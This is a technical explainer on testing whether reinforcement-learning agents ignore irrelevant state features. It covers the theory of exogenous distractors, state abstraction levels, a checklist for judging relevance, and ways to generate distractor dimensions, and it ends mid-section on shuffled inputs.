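# Irrelevant features in reinforcement learning: testing whether agents ignore dimensions that do not affect reward

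## What the test asks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Much of what it observes may have no bearing on its task. For example, a kitchen robot's camera records the view from the window along with the cup the robot has to pick up. An *irrelevant feature* is an observed dimension that affects neither the reward nor the future values of any dimension that does. The test adds such features, called *distractors*, to a task and checks whether the agent still learns as well as it did without them.

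### Reinforcement learning in brief

An agent might have to balance a pole hinged on top of a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The *state* fully describes the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed of rotation. The *observation* is what the agent receives, either those four numbers or a camera image that shows them indirectly. The agent then chooses an *action*, which here is a push to the left or the right. The *transition* function p(s'|s, a) gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. The *reward* R(s, a) is a number that scores the step, such as one point for each moment the pole stays up. If the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning.

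A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the total reward collected in an episode, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this by estimating the optimal *action-value* Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent with the correct action-values can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest value in each state.

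An agent can keep these values in a table if the problem has few states, but a deep agent uses neural networks instead. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which an *encoder* turns the observation into a vector called the *representation*. An actor uses this vector to choose an action, and a critic uses it to estimate the action's value. The reward signal can train all three parts together, so the encoder gets no labels marking which inputs matter.

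Five algorithms come up repeatedly in this literature:

- DQN (deep Q-network) learns action-values with a neural network, for tasks with a fixed menu of separate actions.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) trains an actor and critics for continuous actions such as motor torques, with a bonus for keeping the choice of action varied.
- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) also handles continuous actions, and guards against over-optimism by using the lower of two critics' estimates.
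- PPO (proximal policy optimization) improves the policy directly from fresh experience and limits how far each update can move it.
- Dreamer learns a *world model*, which predicts future representations and rewards, and trains its policy on sequences generated by that model.

### Why distractors leave the best return unchanged

Now let the state have two parts, a relevant part s and an irrelevant part x. For the cart, s is the four numbers above and x might be the air temperature in a distant town. The basic set-up is

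```
p(s', x' | s, x, a) = p(s' | s, a) · p(x' | x)
reward = R(s, a)
```

The relevant part of the state, s, changes in response to the agent's action, a, and is unaffected by the irrelevant part, x. The irrelevant part changes independently of s and a, and the reward depends only on s and a. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) study this structure in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, for agents that observe the world through a camera. Their example is a walk in a park beside a pond. The walker's position is s, and the ducks, ripples and changing light make up x.

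Both lines of the set-up are needed. A feature is *exogenous* if it evolves independently of the agent's actions, and an exogenous feature can still matter a great deal. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give the case of a mobile phone network whose controller has no influence over customer demand, although demand largely determines the reward. (Nor does an irrelevant feature have to be exogenous: the definition that Dietterich gave in 2000, reproduced in *Dynamic probabilistic logic models for effective abstractions in RL* (2021), lets actions affect it.)

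That the optimal action-value ignores x follows by induction on the number of steps left. Write Q_k(s, x, a) for the best expected return when k steps remain. With one step left there is only the immediate reward, so Q_1(s, x, a) = R(s, a), which does not contain x. Suppose that Q_k does not depend on x either. Then

```
Q_{k+1}(s, x, a)
  = R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} Σ_{x'} p(s'|s, a) p(x'|x) max_{a'} Q_k(s', a')
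  = R(s, a) + γ [ Σ_{s'} p(s'|s, a) max_{a'} Q_k(s', a') ] · [ Σ_{x'} p(x'|x) ]
```

The last bracket sums the probabilities of every possible next value of x, so it equals 1 and drops out, leaving an expression that contains only s and a. Efroni and colleagues prove the result this way for episodes of fixed length. The conclusion also holds for tasks without a fixed end, because Q_k approaches the optimal action-value as k grows, provided that γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. Some optimal policy therefore uses only s. Its return is the same whether or not x is present, and no policy that uses x can earn more.

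Adding irrelevant features does not make an environment harder to control, so an agent that scores worse after they are added has learned badly. With most other changes to an environment, a lower score could have either cause. A network that takes a list of numbers as input can reproduce the policy of an *oracle agent* (the same algorithm given only the relevant dimensions) by setting the weights on the extra inputs to zero, so an agent that scores worse than the oracle has failed to find a policy that its network can represent.

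Distractors can eliminate nearly all of an agent's return. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, trained SAC on a simulated arm that has to reach a small target. The arm and target were the same throughout. The oracle agent's return averaged 925 over five runs. The *full-observation agent*, which also received the distractors and had no help in telling the dimensions apart, averaged 748 in the easiest of three settings, 12 in the middle one and 8 in the hardest.

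An agent that fails the test has failed only within some training budget, because irrelevant features make the learning problem harder even though they don't make the control problem harder. If a table has 500 states, adding one irrelevant feature with ten values expands it to 5,000, and a naive learner has to discover the same facts ten times, though it would eventually succeed. Guo and Brunskill (2017), in *Sample Efficient Feature Selection for Factored MDPs*, showed that an algorithm can avoid much of this extra learning. They give the example of making tea, where predicting the sky outside the window might take a weather model but the task needs only the temperature of the water. Under assumptions that they regard as mild, the experience their algorithm needs before it acts nearly optimally grows exponentially with the complexity of the necessary features' dynamics (how many other features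 each one depends on), and the exponent does not include the complexity of unnecessary features such as the sky.

### Noise on a reading and features beside it

This argument requires separating two kinds of noise. In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) distinguish noise added on top of existing features from noise added as extra features. Their example of the first is a car that cannot make out a traffic sign because the sun is right next to it, and their example of the second is a bright billboard in Times Square.

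In the first case the agent receives something like s + ε, a relevant reading with error added, and information about s may be permanently lost. The best achievable return can then fall, so a lower score is no longer evidence that the learner is at fault. In the second case the agent receives the pair (s, x), with s intact. The proof above covers only this second case, and *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) accordingly has separate settings for the two in its toy environments. The labels used in the literature do not reliably distinguish them. Grooten and colleagues call their added dimensions "noise features" because each is a fresh random draw at every step, but these dimensions leave the real readings unchanged. Distractors also do not have to be drawn afresh at every step. The positions of the ducks on the pond carry over from one moment to the next, and a learner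 can waste effort on predicting them.

With images, it can be hard to distinguish irrelevant features from noise in the relevant ones. A video playing behind a simulated robot is irrelevant as long as the robot stays fully visible. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) points to cases in which a moving background or camera overlaps with the robot's own movement and obscures its state. The distractor then acts as noise in the agent's view of the robot, and some of the lost return may be impossible for any learner to recover.

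### Three questions in one test

People who run such tests have asked at least three things, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

The test determines whether the full-observation agent learns as well as the oracle agent by comparing their returns.

A high return does not show that the representation drops the irrelevant feature x, since an actor can ignore part of the vector it receives from the encoder. Researchers therefore examine the vector itself, for instance by training a *probe*, a small predictor that tries to recover some quantity from it. *StarWM* (2026) used probes to test DreamerV3, a version of Dreamer that learns its representation partly by reconstructing what it sees, on images in which the identity of a shape mattered and its position did not. The representation encoded the position with high precision, but the probe's accuracy on the shape had fallen to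 67.6% by the time the model had run fifteen steps ahead without new observations. This was the clean version of the task, in which random position was the only irrelevant factor.

An encoder must also preserve s, not just drop x. One that sent every observation to the same vector would discard x but be useless. Luo and colleagues define perfect denoising to require that two observations get the same representation if they share the same s and different representations if they differ in s.

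Testing on *unseen distractors*, which are values, videos or processes absent from training, shows whether the agent's behaviour survives new values of x. An agent trained in front of a handful of videos may have learned to cope with only those videos. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* is a current example, with every method evaluated on background videos held back from training. A poor score on such a test is hard to interpret alone, because the agent may never have learned the task amid distraction, or it may have learned the task but failed to cope with the new videos. Luo and colleagues complain that most earlier studies of the methods they examine tested only on unseen distractors and so conflated these two failures.

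### From feature selection to deep agents

The problem predates deep reinforcement learning. In *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, Chapman and Kaelbling (1991) proposed the G algorithm, which starts by treating all situations as the same and distinguishes them by an input only when statistics show that the input matters. In one of their domains, G reliably found the optimal policy, while a neural network trained by backpropagation never did, though they tried many parameter settings. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits early work by McCallum with the idea of learning what is irrelevant, and traces it into later research on *state abstraction*, which treats different states as one when the difference does not matter for a stated purpose.

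McCallum also warned that an agent may need a feature to learn the optimal behavior even if it can act optimally without it. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) illustrates this with a four-state problem. An agent first chooses between two actions, one of which gives more immediate reward but leads to a state where less can be earned afterwards. In the second round, the same action is optimal in both of the states the agent might have reached, so it can behave optimally without telling them apart. But if it merges the two states while still learning, both first actions seem to lead to the same place, and it wrongly settles on the one with more immediate reward. The definition used here is strict enough to avoid this problem, since a true distractor has no effect on later reward.

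Whiteson, Stone and colleagues (2005) seem to have been the first to deliberately add useless inputs to an existing task, in *Automatic Feature Selection via Neuroevolution*; Grooten and colleagues know of no earlier example. Their method, FS-NEAT, evolved the choice of inputs along with the network. In a simulated car race, it learned better and faster than the same method without input selection. In *Countering Poisonous Inputs with Memetic Neuroevolution*, Togelius, Schaul and colleagues found that extra inputs can make a task harder. CMA-ES, a strong evolutionary search method, balanced two poles in 90% of runs, but in none when four random inputs were added. When the four extra inputs instead gave the accurate coordinates of the poles' tips, the success rate stayed at 90%, so the number of inputs alone did not cause the failure. They attribute it to the task's instability, since any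 weight left on a random input keeps disturbing the poles.

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Regularization and Feature Selection in Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning*, took another approach, from statistics. They estimated values as a weighted sum of features and penalized the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero.

Researchers returned to the problem at a larger scale with deep networks. In *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a standard learned model of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, worked with five distractor dimensions but got worse as more were added. Grooten and colleagues made up to 99% of the inputs useless, which raised a simulated humanoid's input dimensions from 376 to 37,600. Plain SAC failed to learn a decent policy for the humanoid even at 90%. Their main experiments drew the useless inputs independently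 at random. Liu and colleagues used subtler distractors. Some match the statistics of the robot's real readings, and others drift during the episode, so they correlate with the reward without influencing it.

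## Deciding which features are irrelevant

Experimenters must decide which features the agent can do without before they run the test. If they remove a feature that the oracle agent needs, that agent may score below the full-observation agent, and the gap between their scores no longer measures how much irrelevant features reduce performance.

### Control and reward

Whether a feature is irrelevant seems to depend on whether the agent's actions change it and whether it affects the reward, directly or through other features. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) uses these two distinctions to divide information into four kinds. In the paper's example, a person who wants as much sunlight as possible opens the curtain and scares away a bird outside.

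| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | the curtain; the arm in Reacher | the bird; a counter in a grid world |
| Not controllable | the weather; the ball in Reacher | a distant plane; a video behind the arm |

In Reacher, a simulated task, the reward depends on the distance between an arm and a ball that the simulator places at random. Wang and colleagues also ran the task with natural videos in the background. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes a grid world in which one action subtracts a point from the agent's reward and raises a counter that affects nothing else. Neither the videos nor the counter's value affects the reward, so they are equally legitimate distractors, even though the agent can raise the counter and cannot change the videos.

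Researchers use different rules to decide whether an agent controls a feature. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) calls a feature controllable if the last action changes it directly. By that rule, a driver does not control the surrounding cars, although the paper notes that other drivers react when someone cuts in. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (Trimponias and Dietterich, 2023) calls a feature exogenous only if no action can affect its later values, even indirectly, so the surrounding cars are not exogenous. This report uses the second, stricter rule because an agent can influence a feature indirectly.

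### A target the agent cannot move

A feature can be relevant even if the agent cannot control it, as the ball in Reacher shows. To simplify, suppose that the ball appears on the left or the right with equal probability, that the arm has time to reach only one side, and that touching the ball gives a reward of 1. An agent that sees the ball can get 1 every time, while an agent that does not see it averages 0.5 at best. Selecting inputs by controllability alone would discard the ball's position. *CF-JEPA* (2026) separates controllable from uncontrollable information without any reward data, but its agent receives the goal separately, as an image.

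Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs features that affect the reward but that it cannot control. Wang and colleagues write that optimal control relies only on information that is both controllable and relevant to the reward. Liu, Huang and colleagues reply that a policy needs every feature that influences the reward, whether or not the agent controls it. The two positions are closer than they appear, because Wang and colleagues' result covers only uncontrollable features that do not affect the controllable ones and that affect the reward only by adding a term to it. They also warn against ignoring the wind when sailing. The ball is relevant because its distance from the arm depends on both positions jointly and cannot be split into a separate term for each.

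*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026), a world model, keeps the uncontrollable, reward-relevant cell for this reason. It divides its representation into four groups matching the table. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and a predictor estimates the reward from the two reward-relevant groups. When the researchers changed only the background of a scene, most of the resulting change in the representation fell outside the reward-relevant groups. Training encourages this separation, but nothing enforces it, because the network for each group reads the whole frame.

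### Levels of state abstraction

The four cells sort features by cause and effect. State abstraction instead defines how alike two states must be before an agent may treat them as one. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defined five levels, and Walsh and colleagues summarize what each one guarantees. The right-hand column below concerns Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates a table of action-values after every step.

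| Level | What merged states have in common | Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Model (bisimulation) | rewards, and transitions between merged groups | finds an optimal policy |
| Values under all policies | the value of every action under every policy | finds an optimal policy |
| Optimal values | the optimal value of every action | finds an optimal policy |
| Optimal action and its value | the best action and what it is worth | may never settle, but its preferred actions are optimal |
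| Optimal action | the best action | can settle on a worse policy |

Bisimulation is the strictest level. It merges two states u and v only if both of these lines hold for every action a and every merged group G, a condition that *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also calls model-irrelevance:

```
R(u, a) = R(v, a)
Σ_{w in G} p(w | u, a) = Σ_{w in G} p(w | v, a)
```

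Two states in the same group must give the same reward and lead to each group with the same probability, though they may lead to different members of it. States that differ only in an irrelevant feature meet this condition. If each group contains all the states with the same relevant part s, whatever the value of the irrelevant part x, then the reward R(s, a) for any action a is the same throughout a group. The probability of moving to each group doesn't depend on x either because, as in the earlier proof, the probabilities of x's next values add up to 1. This holds even if actions influence x, as they do with the counter.

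A feature can be necessary at one level and not at another. Suppose opening the curtain gives a reward of 10 on a sunny day and 2 on a cloudy day. On a misty day, it gives 1 immediately and 1 more an hour later, when the mist lifts. Leaving the curtain closed always gives 0, and rewards are not discounted.

- Bisimulation keeps all three kinds of day apart, since their immediate rewards differ.
- At the level of optimal values, the cloudy and misty days merge, because opening the curtain is worth 2 in total on either. The sunny day stays separate.
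- At the level of the optimal action, all three merge and the weather drops out. The best choice is always to open the curtain.

Ignoring the weather does no harm here because the person can't choose it. If the person first had to pick between a cheap cloudy resort and a more expensive sunny one, an agent that treated sunny and cloudy days as the same would choose by price alone. This is the mistake in Jong and Stone's four-state problem.

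In Walsh and colleagues' grid world, the state includes the agent's coordinates X and Y, a counter and a color, and an action called ColorUp costs one point plus the current color number. Their procedure kept Color, X and Y when it had to preserve optimal values, X and Y when it had to preserve the best action and its value, and X alone when it had to preserve only the best action. It dropped the counter in all three cases. Planning with X alone then gave a worse policy. Color is a relevant feature because it changes the penalty a learner gets when it tries ColorUp while exploring. An agent that already acts well can ignore Color and still get the best return, since it never takes ColorUp.

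Few features in real data are exactly irrelevant. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstraction cannot merge any states when no two situations are exactly alike, and they study merging nearly identical states with a limit on the value lost. A tester who removes an almost irrelevant feature should expect the best achievable return to change slightly, and should not attribute a gap of that size to the learner.

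### Exogenous block decision processes

With camera images, a tester cannot simply declare a pixel irrelevant, because the same pixel may show the robot at one moment and the background at the next. The exogenous block Markov decision process of Efroni and colleagues solves this by splitting the hidden state that produces the image into s, which contains what the agent can influence, and x, which contains the rest. The two parts start independently and then follow the transitions given earlier, p(s'|s, a) and p(x'|x).

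The word "block" refers to a further assumption that no image can come from two different hidden states. A perfect decoder could therefore work out the positions of both the walker and the ducks from one picture of the park. The assumption fails if a passer-by can hide the path from the camera.

Under this model, irrelevant detail need not slow learning. Efroni and colleagues give an algorithm for which the amount of experience required grows with the square of the number of relevant states times actions. This amount does not depend directly on the number of irrelevant states, which can be unlimited. The guarantee requires s to evolve almost deterministically.

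Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, removed that requirement for problems with a finite list of features in place of images. Take 20 features with ten values each, of which two are relevant. The full table has 10^20 states, while the relevant part has 100. The experience their algorithm needs grows polynomially with the 100 and with the logarithm of the 20. (It also depends on how hard the relevant states are to reach.)

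It is hard to certify from data that a feature is exogenous, meaning that the agent's actions do not affect it. An action's effect on the feature may be too small to detect with the available experience, or may occur only in a state that takes deliberate planning to reach. For example, a robot pushing buttons at random may never learn that one of them works only once a door is open. The agent's own policy can also create misleading correlations. If the agent turns left whenever a duck appears, the duck's presence and the agent's position become correlated, although neither physically affects the other.

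The split may not be unique, since a feature that evolves on its own can be included in s without violating any of the equations. In these models only s may affect the reward, so the ball in Reacher must be included in s even though the agent cannot move it. "Exogenous" in this branch of the literature therefore means both uncontrollable and irrelevant, a narrower meaning than in this report.

### Rewards the agent cannot influence

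Dietterich and colleagues allow exogenous features to affect the reward. Write c for the part of the state that the agent can influence and y for the exogenous part. They assume that the reward is a sum:

```
R(c, y, a) = R_exo(y) + R_end(c, y, a)
```

Let y be the part of the state that no action affects, and c the rest. The reward is the sum of R_exo, the exogenous reward, which depends only on y, and R_end, which is everything else. The value of a state splits in the same way, into V_exo(y) + V_end(c, y). Because actions don't affect y, the expected total of R_exo is the same under every policy. It adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, so it cannot change which action is best. Any policy that is optimal for R_end alone is therefore optimal for the full problem.

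A feature that changes the reward of every action by the same amount still makes learning noisier. For example, an ice-cream seller is choosing between two spots, A and B. A earns 1 more than B in any weather, and at both spots sun adds 10 and rain subtracts 10. If the seller tries A in the rain and B in the sun, B looks better by 19. The seller has to try both spots many times for the effect of the weather to average out.

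Dietterich and colleagues put a number on this with Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often an average strays far from its true value. To estimate a policy's expected return to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to run

```
N = Var(return) / (δ ε²)
```

episodes. Suppose that the return has a variance of 100, of which the weather contributes 99 and everything else 1, and that the two parts are uncorrelated. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 8,000 episodes. Without the weather's contribution it gives 80. Removing the exogenous reward does not always help, however. If bad weather tends to coincide with high earnings from other causes, the swings partly cancel and the total can be steadier than R_end by itself. The bound falls exactly when the variance of the exogenous return exceeds minus twice its covariance with the rest.

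To remove the exogenous reward, Trimponias and Dietterich train a regression model to predict the reward from the exogenous features y alone, subtract the prediction, and let the agent learn from what remains. This greatly sped up learning in their experiments. They leave y in the observation because the endogenous reward R_end may also depend on it. For example, the best settings in the mobile phone network depend on where the customers are.

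Hiding y from the agent would not have the same effect, because the reward would still vary with the weather, which the agent could no longer observe. Such a feature is a poor distractor even when the best policy ignores it. An oracle agent that doesn't observe the weather can't use it to predict rewards, so it might well learn more slowly than the full-observation agent.

### Hard cases

Relevance depends on the reward function, so a feature that is irrelevant to one task may be needed for the next. If every state gives the same reward, bisimulation merges all states into one, as Efroni and colleagues note. A representation that drops the color of a cup is correct while the robot has to pick up any cup, but useless once it has to pick up the red one. Walsh and colleagues' cautious rule for moving an abstraction to new tasks is to keep any feature that was relevant in at least one earlier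 task. Even this can fail if there were few earlier tasks or the new one is unusual.

A feature can affect the best action in only part of a task. In a simulated taxi problem, Jong and Stone found that the passenger's destination does not affect the best action until the passenger is in the taxi. The destination still determines where the taxi will later earn its reward, so it is relevant from the start of the episode under the definition used here.

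If the pole's angle appears twice in the observation, an agent can still act optimally after losing one copy, but not after losing both. Jong and Stone make this point about duplicated variables in general. Checking features one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that both copies can be removed. A copy added as a distractor also makes the representation harder to interpret, because an encoder that keeps the copy and drops the original has lost no information.

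Statistical tests of relevance can also mislead. Liu, Huang and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a feature is relevant exactly when it still helps predict future reward once the recent actions and the previous values of the relevant features are known. A copy of the angle would generally count as relevant by this criterion, even though changing the copy by hand would not affect the task.

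When part of the state s is hidden from the agent, a feature is irrelevant only if it has no effect on the task and adds no information about the hidden part beyond what the agent's other observations, past and present, already provide. For example, a flag on the shore does not move a sailing boat. The flag is irrelevant if the agent's instruments measure the wind, but otherwise it may be the agent's only evidence of the wind, and removing it would then lower the best achievable return. The proof that distractors leave the best return unchanged does not cover this case because it assumed that the agent could see all of s, which the block assumption guarantees for images.

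In a task with a time limit, the time remaining is relevant even though no action can change it and it does not affect the rest of the state. Suppose an agent can take 1 point and stop, or walk for three steps to collect 10. With three steps left it should walk, but with two left it should take the point. The relevance of time is easy to miss because theoretical work often includes it implicitly. Trimponias and Dietterich index every value by the number of steps left, and Efroni, Foster and colleagues allow a different policy at each step. A deep agent with one policy for the whole episode needs the time as an input. A distractor that drifts steadily during the episode can then act as a clock, so an agent that uses it is not necessarily making a mistake.

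### A checklist before the test

1. Write down the reward, the time limit, and any later tasks that the same representation has to serve. A feature is irrelevant only relative to these.
2. Trace the feature through the simulator's code. It must not enter the reward, or the update of any other feature that eventually reaches the reward.
3. Do not use controllability as a shortcut. The agent cannot move the ball in Reacher but needs to see it, and it can raise the counter but has no use for it.
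4. Change the feature by hand and leave everything else alone. Replay the same actions with the same random draws, and confirm that the rewards and the relevant features come out identical. Include states that random actions rarely reach.
5. Check that the agent can still observe every relevant variable without the feature. If the task has a time limit, give both the oracle agent and the full-observation agent a clock.
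6. Remove all the candidate features together as well as singly, so that two copies of one relevant reading do not vouch for each other.
7. If the code is not available, collect data with a policy that ignores the candidate features, and treat the result as provisional. Failing to detect an effect does not prove that there is none.

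## Adding irrelevant dimensions to a state vector

When an agent receives its state as a list of numbers, an experimenter can add distractors by appending more numbers to the list. The difficulty of the test depends partly on how those numbers change. They can be drawn at random, vary like real readings, respond to the agent's actions or rise during the episode.

### MDP Playground

Rajan and colleagues built MDP Playground to generate small tasks in which an experimenter can switch on one source of difficulty at a time, and irrelevant features are one of these. The discrete tasks have eight states and eight actions by default. A randomly generated table gives the next state for each state and action, reaching certain states earns a reward of 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Switching on irrelevant features adds a second state variable, x, with a table of its own:

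```
s' = P_rel(s, a_rel)
x' = P_irr(x, a_irr)
reward = 1 if s' is a rewarded state, otherwise 0
```

The agent now chooses two actions at every step, one for each table. This makes x controllable but still irrelevant, like the counter in Walsh and colleagues' grid world. Some values of s end the episode, but no value of x does.

In the continuous tasks, the agent moves a point towards a target. Each action dimension drives one coordinate of the point, and in the simplest version

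```
position_i' = position_i + action_i · time_unit / inertia
```

The experimenter lists which coordinates are relevant. The reward at each step is how much closer the point has moved to the target in those coordinates. The other coordinates follow the same equation but have no target, so the agent can learn which coordinates matter only by using the reward. For larger continuous tasks such as simulated robots, the package runs one of these toy environments alongside the robot, appends the toy state to the robot's readings and ignores the toy reward.

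In an earlier version of the paper, Rajan and colleagues kept two relevant coordinates and added irrelevant ones. They ran TD3, SAC and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient, the algorithm that TD3 improves on) with ten random seeds each. Coordinates ran from −10 to 10 and actions from −1 to 1, and an episode ended at the target or after 100 steps. This gave the agents plenty of time, because with the default settings a point can reach the target from any corner in about ten steps. The rewards along the way add up to the distance the point has covered. DDPG's performance fell when they added irrelevant coordinates, and they describe the results for TD3 and SAC as qualitatively similar.

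This fall could come from the added coordinates or from the added actions, because each new coordinate also brings a new action for the agent to explore. In the original discrete task, a table of action-values has 8 × 8 = 64 entries. Adding an irrelevant variable with eight values would expand it to 512, but adding eight irrelevant actions as well expands it to 4,096. To measure the effect of the irrelevant observations alone, the oracle agent should observe only the relevant coordinates but still have to choose all the actions.

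### Distractors that evolve on their own

The remaining distractors are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to ignore, although their number and size also affect the difficulty. In the formulas, ε_t is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The simplest distractor is independent Gaussian noise:

```
x_t = σ ε_t
```

It tests whether the agent can learn to disregard inputs that have no pattern at all. Grooten and colleagues used it with σ = 1 in the main experiments on what they call the "extremely noisy environment". They set the amount of noise as a fraction of all the inputs, which gives

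```
total dimensions = original dimensions / (1 − noise fraction)
```

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 17 original state dimensions. When 90% of the dimensions are distractors, the state vector has 17 / 0.1 = 170 dimensions, of which 153 are distractors. At 99%, it has 1,700, of which 1,683 are distractors. The number of distractors therefore grows elevenfold between 90% and 99%. Reporting the number of distractors per original dimension, which rises from 9 to 99, shows this increase more clearly than reporting the percentage.

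The extra inputs also enlarge the network. Grooten and colleagues' agents have 256 units in the first layer, so 153 distractors add 153 × 256 = 39,168 weights, about a third of the 110,592 weights in TD3's actor at this noise level.

The size of the noise matters as well as the number of noisy inputs. Suppose the real readings have a variance of 1 and the first layer starts with random weights of similar size on every input. With σ = 1, the distractors contribute nine times as much variance to each unit as the real readings. With σ = 16, the largest value that Grooten and colleagues tried, they contribute 9 × 16² = 2,304 times as much.

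Many real distractors, such as the temperature in a distant town, change gradually. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process models this with a value that wanders at random but keeps being pulled back towards its average. Sampled at regular steps, with an average of 0, it becomes

```
x_{t+1} = ρ x_t + σ √(1 − ρ²) ε_t        with ρ between 0 and 1
```

Here σ is the long-run standard deviation of x, and ρ is the correlation between one value and the next. With ρ = 0.95, the correlation between values falls to half after 13 to 14 steps, and the present value accounts for about 90% of the variance of the next one. This distractor tests whether an agent spends effort on something predictable but useless. A world model that has to predict the whole observation can greatly reduce its error by tracking x, even though this adds nothing to the return. Liu and colleagues use such processes, along with regular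 oscillators.

An agent or a filter might still tell these distractors from real readings by their typical size or speed of change. To prevent this, an experimenter can record a real feature and measure its mean m, standard deviation v and step-to-step correlation ρ, then generate a distractor with the same three values:

```
x_{t+1} = m + ρ (x_t − m) + v √(1 − ρ²) ε_t
```

Liu and colleagues match the scale, variance, autocorrelation and frequency content of their "mimicking" distractors to those of real readings. This tests whether the agent can identify the relevant features by their effects, since their individual statistics no longer distinguish them. The reference scale for each task is σ_ref = 0.5 + 0.05 × (number of real dimensions), which is 1.7 for a walking robot with 24 dimensions and 0.75 for a cart and pole with five.

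Grooten and colleagues instead match the whole distribution of values. They train an agent in the ordinary environment, make a histogram of each feature's values and draw the distractors from these histograms. At 90% noise, HalfCheetah gets nine distractors imitating each real feature. But each distractor value is drawn independently, so the distractors jump from step to step while the real features change smoothly. The histograms also come from a trained agent, and an untrained agent produces different feature values, so the distractors may resemble the real features less closely at the start of training than at the end.

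Neither method reproduces the relationships between features, such as the link between a joint's angle and its speed. The continuous tasks in MDP Playground come closer because their irrelevant coordinates follow the same equations of motion as the relevant ones.

### Distractors tied to actions or time

The simplest distractor that responds to the agent is a linear function of its last action:

```
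x_{t+1} = w · a_t + σ ε_t
```

The experimenter draws the weights w at random once and keeps them fixed. This tests whether a method confuses control with relevance. For example, a method that keeps whatever helps to work out the agent's last action will keep x. To vary the degree of control, Liu and colleagues blend the two kinds of behaviour:

```
x_{t+1} = α g(s_t, a_t) + (1 − α) z_t
```

Here g is a nonlinear function that responds to the action, z is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, and α sets how the two are mixed. The distractor is entirely exogenous at α = 0.

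Action-driven distractors can become relevant when the last action is part of the state, as it is when a motor responds with a delay or the reward penalizes sudden changes of action. An agent that cannot otherwise observe the last action can then recover it from x. Including the last action in both agents' observations solves this problem.

Distractors can also correlate with actions without responding to them. Liu and colleagues generated a hidden signal that drove 12 distractors and also perturbed the actions of the policy that collected their data. They used this set-up to test methods for selecting inputs, but did not train agents on the task with it. When comparing returns, it matters where the signal enters. If it disturbs the motors after the agent has chosen an action, the distractors carry information about the disturbance, and an agent that uses them can do better than the oracle.

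A distractor that rises during the episode can look as if it causes reward. A walking robot usually earns more per step once it has got up to speed, so anything else that rises over the same period will correlate with its reward. Liu and colleagues combine three ingredients, which can be written as

```
x_t = 1 − exp(−kt) + b sin(2πft + φ) + u_t
```

The first part climbs quickly and then levels off. With k = 0.01, it reaches 0.63 after 100 steps and 0.95 after 300. The second part oscillates at about the frequency of the robot's gait, and u is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. This distractor tests whether the agent mistakes a correlation with reward for a cause of it. It also roughly indicates how much time has passed, so both agents need the time as an input if the task has a time limit.

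Liu and colleagues combine these types in three settings:

| Setting | Ornstein-Uhlenbeck and similar | Oscillators | Mimicking | Correlated with reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Medium | 12 | 4 | 28 | 6 | 50 |
| Hard | 18 | 8 | 60 | 14 | 100 |

From the easy to the medium setting, the number of distractors grows more than eightfold and two new types appear, so either change could explain a fall in return. The medium and hard settings have similar proportions of each type and differ mainly in the number of distractors. To find out which type lowers return, an experimenter would have to hold the number fixed and vary the type.

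### Mixing and shuffling the inputs

In all the cases above, every input is either relevant or irrelevant, and an agent could succeed by disconnecting the irrelevant ones. A random projection removes this possibility by blending them:

```
observation = M · [s, x]
```

M can be a random rotation that the experimenter draws once and keeps fixed. For example, if the relevant number is s = 3, the distractor is x = 5, and M rotates them by 45 degrees, the agent receives (s − x)/√2 ≈ −1.41 and (s + x)/√2 ≈ 5.66. Adding these and dividing by √2 gives back 3, but neither number alone is enough to determine s.

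Mixing s and x with a matrix M tests whether the agent can find a relevant combination of inputs. A filter that keeps or drops whole inputs fails this test because every input now carries some of s. A neural network can still pass, since its first layer can learn the combination that cancels x. The best achievable return is therefore unchanged if M can be inverted. If M instead reduces 170 numbers to 50, x generally can't be fully separated from s, and the distractors become noise on the readings. The experimenter should also put s and x on similar scales before mixing them, or the larger one will dominate every input.

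Grooten and colleagues use a different complication, in which the inputs stay separate but change places:

```
observation = P_k · [s, x]        with k = the number of shuffles so far
```

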